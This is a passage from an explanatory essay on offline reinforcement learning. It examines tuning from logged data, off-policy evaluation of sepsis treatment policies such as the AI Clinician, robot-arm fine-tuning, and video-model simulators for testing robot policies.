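Trying more policies didn't always lead to a better choice. Suppose one policy always scores 90, while several others score 100 half the time and 40 otherwise, for an average of 70. An engineer who tries the reliable policy and one of the others once each, then picks the higher scorer, will choose the worse policy half the time. If the engineer tries three of the unreliable policies instead of one, the chance of a wrong choice rises to 88%, because at least one of them will probably score 100. Jackson and colleagues found unreliable policies like these among those that ReBRAC trained on Hopper's medium data.

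They also point out that many model-based methods, including NEUBAY, get a different kind of outside help. These methods use the simulator's own rule for when an episode ends, for instance because the robot has fallen, so the learner doesn't have to predict falls from the data. In AntMaze this rule provides even more information, since an episode ends early only when the robot has reached the goal.

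### Tuning from the log alone

Fellows and colleagues reply that the dataset can guide the tuning. Their method SOReL trains an ensemble of world models and a policy with memory, then tunes all the settings without online trials. TOReL applies similar tuning to existing methods such as IQL, ReBRAC, MOPO and MOReL.

Fellows and colleagues first choose the world model's settings using the posterior information loss, I, which they define as the average relative entropy between the true outcomes and the models' predictions. For models that predict normal distributions, I is the squared error of the ensemble's average prediction plus the spread of the individual predictions around that average. The settings they choose keep I small and the two terms roughly equal. An error much larger than the spread means that the ensemble is too confident.

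They then choose the policy's settings. They train a policy with each combination, run it in the ensemble's models, and keep the combination with the highest median return.

The theory behind this limits a Bayes-optimal policy's loss relative to the best policy to at most

2R √(1 − e^(−I/(1−γ)))

where R is the largest possible loss and I is the largest information loss under any policy. At γ = 0.99, a value of 0.001 for I gives a bound of 62% of R, and a value of 0.00001 gives 6%. The models therefore have to be extremely accurate before the bound says much, but the formula does give a reason to keep I small.

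In tests, SOReL's median predicted return was close to the true return once the dataset was large enough. Its average error was 120 on HalfCheetah and 70 on Hopper, compared with 470 and 550 for fitted Q-evaluation, a standard way to estimate a policy's value from logged data. When SOReL was wrong on small datasets, it tended to underestimate the return. The datasets were favourable, though, because Fellows and colleagues had collected them to cover a wide range of states and actions.

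TOReL's tuning was also tested on existing benchmark data, where its predicted returns had a strong, statistically significant correlation with the true returns on 18 of 28 tuning tasks. With ReBRAC, Jackson and colleagues' online procedure needed between 5,000 and 36,000 additional samples from the real environment to match TOReL's choice on four datasets, and it did not match it on a fifth dataset within the budget. These comparisons cover about 2,000 training runs, too many to repeat each one, so it is uncertain how much the results would vary between repetitions.

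This is good evidence that one can tune without online trials on data like these, but it doesn't solve the problem of missing actions. The bound holds only if the information loss is small along the path of every policy, including one that always presses an untried button B. In practice, Fellows and colleagues estimate the error term from recorded data, which contain no presses of B. If all the models wrongly predict a reward for pressing B, both terms stay small, and choosing the highest predicted return then favours policies that press it.

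Fellows and colleagues accept that value estimates are biased when coverage is poor, and they recommend pessimistic methods in those cases. They expect a wide spread between the models to signal the problem, which it will unless the models all have the same error. The correlations are also only partly reassuring, because 10 of the 28 tasks lacked a strong, significant one. Calculating a correlation requires the true returns, so an engineer with only logged data can't directly check whether a new task resembles those 10 or the other 18.

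## Evidence from hospitals, robots and other real settings

Benchmark scores come from running the finished policy in a simulator. No hospital has a simulator that shows what an untried dose would do to a patient, and doctors can't experiment on patients just to score a policy. Medical researchers therefore try to estimate a policy's value from records of how doctors treated past patients. Robotics researchers can usually run a few real trials, and some now use video models as simulators.

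### Estimating a new policy's value from old records

Off-policy evaluation means estimating one policy's value from data that another policy produced. The standard method, importance weighting, counts a patient more heavily the more closely the treatment matched what the new policy would have chosen. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give each patient a weight that is a product over all the decisions in the record:

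weight = Π π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s)

The numerator is the probability that the new policy gives treatment a in state s, and the denominator is the probability that the doctors give it. Multiplying each patient's result by the weight and averaging over all patients gives the estimate. With enough records, the estimate approaches the correct value if there is no confounding and the doctors sometimes gave every treatment the new policy would give.

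Suppose doctors make ten decisions per patient, each between two equally likely treatments, and the new policy always prescribes one particular treatment at each decision. Each decision that matches the policy multiplies the patient's weight by 1/0.5 = 2, and a single mismatch makes the weight zero. Only about 1 patient in 1,024 matches on all ten, so in 10,000 records, about ten patients have a weight of 1,024 and the rest have a weight of zero.

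If ten patients match and eight survive, the estimated survival rate is 8 × 1,024/10,000, or 82%. But thirteen could easily match by chance, and if eleven of those survive, the estimate is 113%. The usual fix is weighted importance sampling, which divides by the total weight instead of the number of patients. Here it gives the survival rate among the matching patients, 11/13 or 85%. This estimate can't exceed 100%, but it still depends on very few patients. Eight survivors out of ten are compatible with a true survival rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

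Treatments missing from the data cause a different problem. If the new policy starts with a treatment that no doctor ever gave, no patient's record matches the policy, so the method gives no estimate. If the policy uses that treatment only for the sickest patients, the records of patients who never became that sick can still match. The method then returns a normal-looking estimate based only on those patients, and the untested part of the policy doesn't affect it.

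### Twenty-five patients out of 3,855

Gottesman and colleagues measured how serious this problem is for sepsis, a severe infection that damages the organs. They used records of 19,275 intensive-care patients from MIMIC-III, a public database from a Boston hospital. Every four hours, a policy chose one of 25 treatments, each combining one of five dose levels of intravenous fluid with one of five dose levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The only reward came at the end and depended on whether the patient survived.

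They learned a policy from 80% of the patients and evaluated it on the other 3,855.

| Policy | Patients with nonzero weight | Their average stay, in four-hour steps |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 25 | 3.7 |
| Doctors' most common treatment in each state | 167 | 6 |

The average stay in the full dataset was 13 steps. Short stays involve fewer decisions that could disagree with the policy, so the few patients who count are also unusual.

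One of the weighted estimators ranked a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors above all the others, including the doctors' own. The patients whose treatment matched that policy were those who needed neither, and they were less ill to begin with. The estimate from the learned table of transitions was too high. It put the value of the learned policy at about 70, although saving every patient would be worth only about 50 for stays of average length.

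The learned policies also tended to recommend very little treatment for the sickest patients, which was clinically absurd. Nearly all of those patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The records contained no similar patients who had gone untreated, so, as in the button B problem, the algorithm selected the option with no bad outcomes on record.

Some researchers avoid importance weights by plotting mortality against the gap between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommends. These plots can make a bad policy look good. Gottesman and colleagues got the same U-shaped curve, with deaths lowest where the gap was zero, for a policy that chose treatments at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, and most recommended doses were so small that they looked like zero on the plot. Nearly every policy's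 curve therefore showed that patients on low doses tend to survive.

### The AI Clinician

Gottesman and colleagues published their warnings shortly before the best-known system of this kind appeared, and three of them helped build it. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues described the system in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). They trained it on 17,083 admissions from MIMIC-III and tested it on 79,073 admissions from 128 other American hospitals.

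They sorted the patients' measurements into 750 states and counted how often each of the 25 treatments led from one state to another. This table of counts is a simple world model, and they used it to find the policy with the highest expected reward, where survival was worth +100 and death −100. They excluded transitions seen fewer than five times to keep the policy within the observed data, but some of the remaining estimates could still be based on very few patients. If a treatment has an 80% survival rate and only five patients in the data received it, there is about a one in three chance that all five survived and the treatment looks perfect.

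Komorowski and colleagues built 500 versions of the model and kept the one with the highest lower confidence bound. In the separate test hospitals, its policy had an estimated value of 84.5 under weighted importance sampling, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' policy. The system recommended less fluid than doctors gave, and it would have put patients on vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the recommendations.

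The size of the claimed improvement is a reason to doubt it. Gottesman and colleagues give a rough conversion in which a policy's value is about 100γᵀ(1 − 2m), where T is the average number of steps and m is the mortality rate. With the AI Clinician's γ of 0.99 and an average of 14.4 steps, the doctors' value of 56.9 corresponds to a mortality of about 17%, close to the 16.4% in the test hospitals. The AI policy's value of 84.5 corresponds to about 1%, or about 8% without any discounting. Komorowski and colleagues themselves note that attempts over the previous 10 to 15 years to develop new treatments that reduce sepsis deaths had all failed, so a fall this large from adjusting two existing treatments is hard to believe.

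The number could come from a few unusual patients. A single mismatch with the policy's recommended treatment would make a patient's weight zero, so for the evaluation Komorowski and colleagues let the policy pick that treatment 99% of the time and the other 24 treatments the remaining 1%. Every patient then has some weight, but the weights are very unequal. If doctors give the recommended treatment 5% of the time and some other treatment 10% of the time, a match multiplies the weight by 0.99/0.05, or about 20, while the other treatment multiplies it by about 0.004. One disagreement therefore makes a patient's weight nearly 5,000 times smaller than a match would.

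Testing in other hospitals protects against having picked a lucky model out of 500, but not against a bias in the estimator, because both tests used the same estimator. Mortality was lower among patients whose doses matched the model's, but the same kind of evidence also favoured random treatment in Gottesman and colleagues' plots.

### Jeter and colleagues' objections

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) responded with *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis?* They trained their own model on 5,366 patients who had received both fluids and vasopressors, and examined its recommendations for individual patients. They found that a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors did.

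Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the no-drug policy scores well because only the healthiest patients received no drugs. They argue that if the same bias explained their own result, the AI Clinician would mostly recommend no drugs, but it recommends more vasopressors than doctors give.

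This answers only part of the objection. The recommendations came from the table of transitions, but the bias is in the method that scored them. A policy that recommends plenty of drugs can still get its score mainly from patients with short stays and good prospects. Settling the question would require knowing which patients received most of the weight, as in Gottesman and colleagues' count of 25.

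In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues also defend the accuracy of the table. They used it to simulate 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy and got a mortality of 22.47%, against 22.5% in the data. The agreement is impressive, but the behaviour policy is the one case where theory already predicts that a model fitted to the log will do well. The simulation can't show whether the table is accurate for patients who receive the AI's treatments.

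In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients received the treatment that the AI recommends, so most of its recommendations have some precedent in the data. In the other 237 states, at most 5% of patients received it. Matches become much rarer over a whole stay, because the probabilities of agreement at each step multiply. If doctors agreed with a policy half the time at each step, about 1 patient in 8,000 would receive the recommended treatment at all 13 steps.

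Komorowski and colleagues have a stronger objection to Jeter and colleagues' replication, which used a different model and a smaller, more selected group of patients. They also object to drawing conclusions from one patient's record, in which doctors tolerated very low blood pressure for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressors. In their reply, they suggest that something outside the data explains this. That is probably true, but treatment decisions that depend on unrecorded information are also a sign of confounding.

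The two sides disagree less about practice. Komorowski and colleagues call the system "nowhere near ready" as a medical device, and they accept that four-hour time steps are coarse. Researchers still study the choice of step length, for example in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025).

### Tests at the bedside

The AI Clinician has since moved slowly towards use with patients. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), Festor, Jia and colleagues, a team that included the system's developers, defined four clinical hazards in sepsis treatment and used them to assess the system's safety. Such a check can catch dangers that doctors already know about, but it doesn't measure whether patients would live longer.

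A registry entry, Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, describes two further stages. In the first, the system ran in "shadow mode", and off-duty doctors looked at its recommendations for anonymised patients. In the second, it was to run in real time on bedside computers in four intensive-care units in England. Imperial College London's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system* states that such a study aims to confirm that the software is robust and reliable in a working unit.

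A June 2026 copy of the same entry, *AI Clinician XP2*, lists a planned enrolment of 64 patients, a completion date of June 2023 and an unknown study status, with no update since February 2023. Even if completed, a study of that size could not test the original claim, because a randomised trial needs roughly 6,000 patients in each group to detect a fall in mortality from 20% to 18%.

Other experiments study how doctors respond to AI advice. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* uses 24 patient scenarios to measure how the AI Clinician's suggestions change what doctors prescribe. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), experts rate the possible combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses in each case, and the highest-rated combination counts as optimal. Expert ratings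 provide information about doses that a patient never received, but comparing a policy with them measures its agreement with experts, so it can't show that the policy is better than the experts.

*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* describes most of the evidence on AI-guided fluid treatment as retrospective, and *From Protocols to Phenotypes* finds that most AI models for intensive care are still being developed or validated.

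### Twenty real trials on a robot arm

A robot can try an action whose predicted result is doubtful and see what happens, as long as failure does little harm. Such tests are useful because planners exploit errors in learned models on real machines. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020) describes robots that learned to predict camera images from their own recorded movements, then searched for actions whose predicted result looked like a goal image. The robots could put an apple on a plate or fold a pair of shorts, but their performance was inconsistent because the planner could exploit inaccuracies in the model and the reward function.

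In *Finetuning Offline World Models in the Real World*, Feng, Hansen and colleagues (2023) measured how much a few extra trials help. They trained a world model on 120 to 216 recorded attempts per task by a robot arm with a camera. The arm then made 20 more attempts, and they continued training on equal parts old and new data.

The arm plans by simulating short sequences of actions in the model. As in MOPO, each simulated step carries a penalty for uncertainty, here measured by disagreement among five Q-networks. The penalty shrinks as new trials reduce this disagreement, so the arm can gradually do more.

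The table gives the percentage of successful attempts. A distractor is an irrelevant object in view. The last five rows cover changes that the original data didn't contain.

| Task | Before new trials | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 72 | 94 | 89 |
| Pick up an object | 0 | 33 | 50 |
| Put a pot in a sink | 11 | 56 | 78 |
| Reach, with a distractor | 22 | 22 | 62 |
| Reach, different object shape | 44 | 44 | 78 |
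| Pick up, with distractors | 22 | 56 | 67 |
| Pick up, different object colour | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pot, with a distractor | 0 | 50 | 67 |

Each figure is an average over only 18 attempts, so the rise from 22% to 67% is a rise from 4 successes to 12. The 95% interval is about 9% to 45% for the first rate and 44% to 84% for the second. The improvement is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

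The arm may have failed with the new colour because it received a reward only when it succeeded. If it never picked up the object, its twenty trials gave it no reward to learn from. Feng and colleagues conclude that transfer may fail when the initial model earns no reward. The arm can still learn after starting with a score of zero, as the last row shows, presumably because it succeeded at least once during practice. New data about a changed situation are therefore not enough if they include no successes.

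The make-up of the original log mattered more than its size. With 100 recordings from a noisy imitation policy, the arm never reached the target before its new trials, and it did no better with 100 recordings than with 50. Adding just 20 recordings from a half-trained agent that had tried other things raised the success rate from 0% to 72%. After 20 real trials, the success rate was 89% with or without those added recordings, so a few varied attempts helped whether they were in the original log or came later.

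### A video model as a test bench

Testing a general-purpose robot is expensive because there are always new objects, rooms and instructions to test it on. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tried to do some of this testing in a video model. They trained the company's Veo 2 video generator further on robot recordings. Given a camera image and a series of robot poses, the model generates what the robot's four cameras would show next. The policy being tested responds to these images as it would to real ones.

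One study compared a simulator's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of a two-armed robot. For eight versions of a policy on five familiar tasks, the predicted success rates correlated strongly with the real ones. The predicted rates were too low overall, so an engineer could use them to choose between policies but not to estimate how often a policy would fail.

The harder test used scenes unlike the training data. Choromanski and colleagues edited the first image to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object to pick up, then built the same scenes in the real world. For their best policy, the correlation between predicted and real success across these kinds of change was 0.86. The simulator correctly predicted that extra toys would reduce success the least and unfamiliar objects the most.

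A correlation across only four conditions is weak evidence by itself. Four pairs of unrelated random numbers would have a correlation at least that high one time in fourteen. Choromanski and colleagues also report a ranking error of 0.06, so the simulator's ranking was good but not perfect. For each condition, they take the largest difference in real success rate between it and any condition that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then average these differences across conditions. For example, swapping two of the four conditions would give an error of 0.06 if their real success rates differed by 12 percentage points.

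The method had several limitations. All the policies did badly when the robot had to handle unfamiliar objects, so they were hard to tell apart. Contact with small objects was often unrealistic, and in one video a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was touching another. Episodes lasted only eight seconds, and people had to judge every video.

The simulator also predicted some dangerous behaviour. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it did so with scissors still inside. The team reproduced both scenes with props, and the real robot did the same. Finding such cases without endangering anyone is an advantage. But these are chosen examples, so they don't show how many predicted dangers were false alarms or how many real ones the simulator missed.

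These results provide little evidence about model exploitation, because the policies had learned from human demonstrations and no training process had searched for errors in the simulator. Training a policy to score well in the same video model would be a much harder test, like the one Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom simulation failed. The direction of the error can also vary, since Veo's predictions were too low, whereas the *WorldOracle* example was a false success.

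### Chemical plants and cars

Engineers in the process industries often start with equations from physics and chemistry. As long as the equations are right, there is more reason to trust their predictions outside the logged data than a neural network's. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes uncertainty about the parameters of a known equation from uncertainty about the equation's form. More measurements under normal operation may resolve only the uncertainty about parameters.

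For biological production processes, they describe work by Petsagkourakis and others that first trains a policy in an approximate model, then continues training it on the real process. This policy outperformed a standard controller that plans with a nonlinear model because it handled the model's errors better. Zhang and Li's approach keeps updating the model as the plant changes, for instance when a catalyst wears out. Like Feng and colleagues' robot arm, both approaches rely on new data from the system they control, so neither is evidence that previously recorded data alone is enough.

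Choromanski and colleagues point to similar work in driving by Wayve, a company that develops self-driving software. Its GAIA-3 world model generates edited traffic scenes for evaluating safety. For example, a developer can test how a driving policy reacts to a pedestrian who steps out earlier than in the recording. The test shows the policy's real reaction, but the world model still predicts what happens as a result.

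### Rare failures and unpublished ones

Small samples are a particular problem for safety, because the failures that matter most are rare. If a robot completes 18 attempts without an accident, its true accident rate could still be as high as 15%. Being 95% confident that the rate is below one in a thousand requires about 3,000 accident-free attempts, all under the conditions in which the robot will work. Choromanski and colleagues' 1,600 trials are a lot for robotics, but they are spread over several policies, tasks and kinds of scene.

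Published results are also a selected sample. If ten teams train a policy on logs, two find that it works, and only those two publish, readers see two successes and no failures. Nobody knows how strong this effect is in hospitals and factories, where an organisation that drops a disappointing system has little reason to publish. Feng and colleagues' row of zeros for the new colour is valuable partly because such results rarely appear alongside successes.

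The evidence therefore isn't enough to estimate how often policies learned from logs fail, or to tell whether most real deployments go well. It does include documented cases of the predicted errors, such as the sepsis policies that would have withheld treatment from the sickest patients. Gottesman and colleagues caught that error because doctors could see that the advice made no sense. A wrong recommendation that looked medically reasonable would have been much harder to notice.
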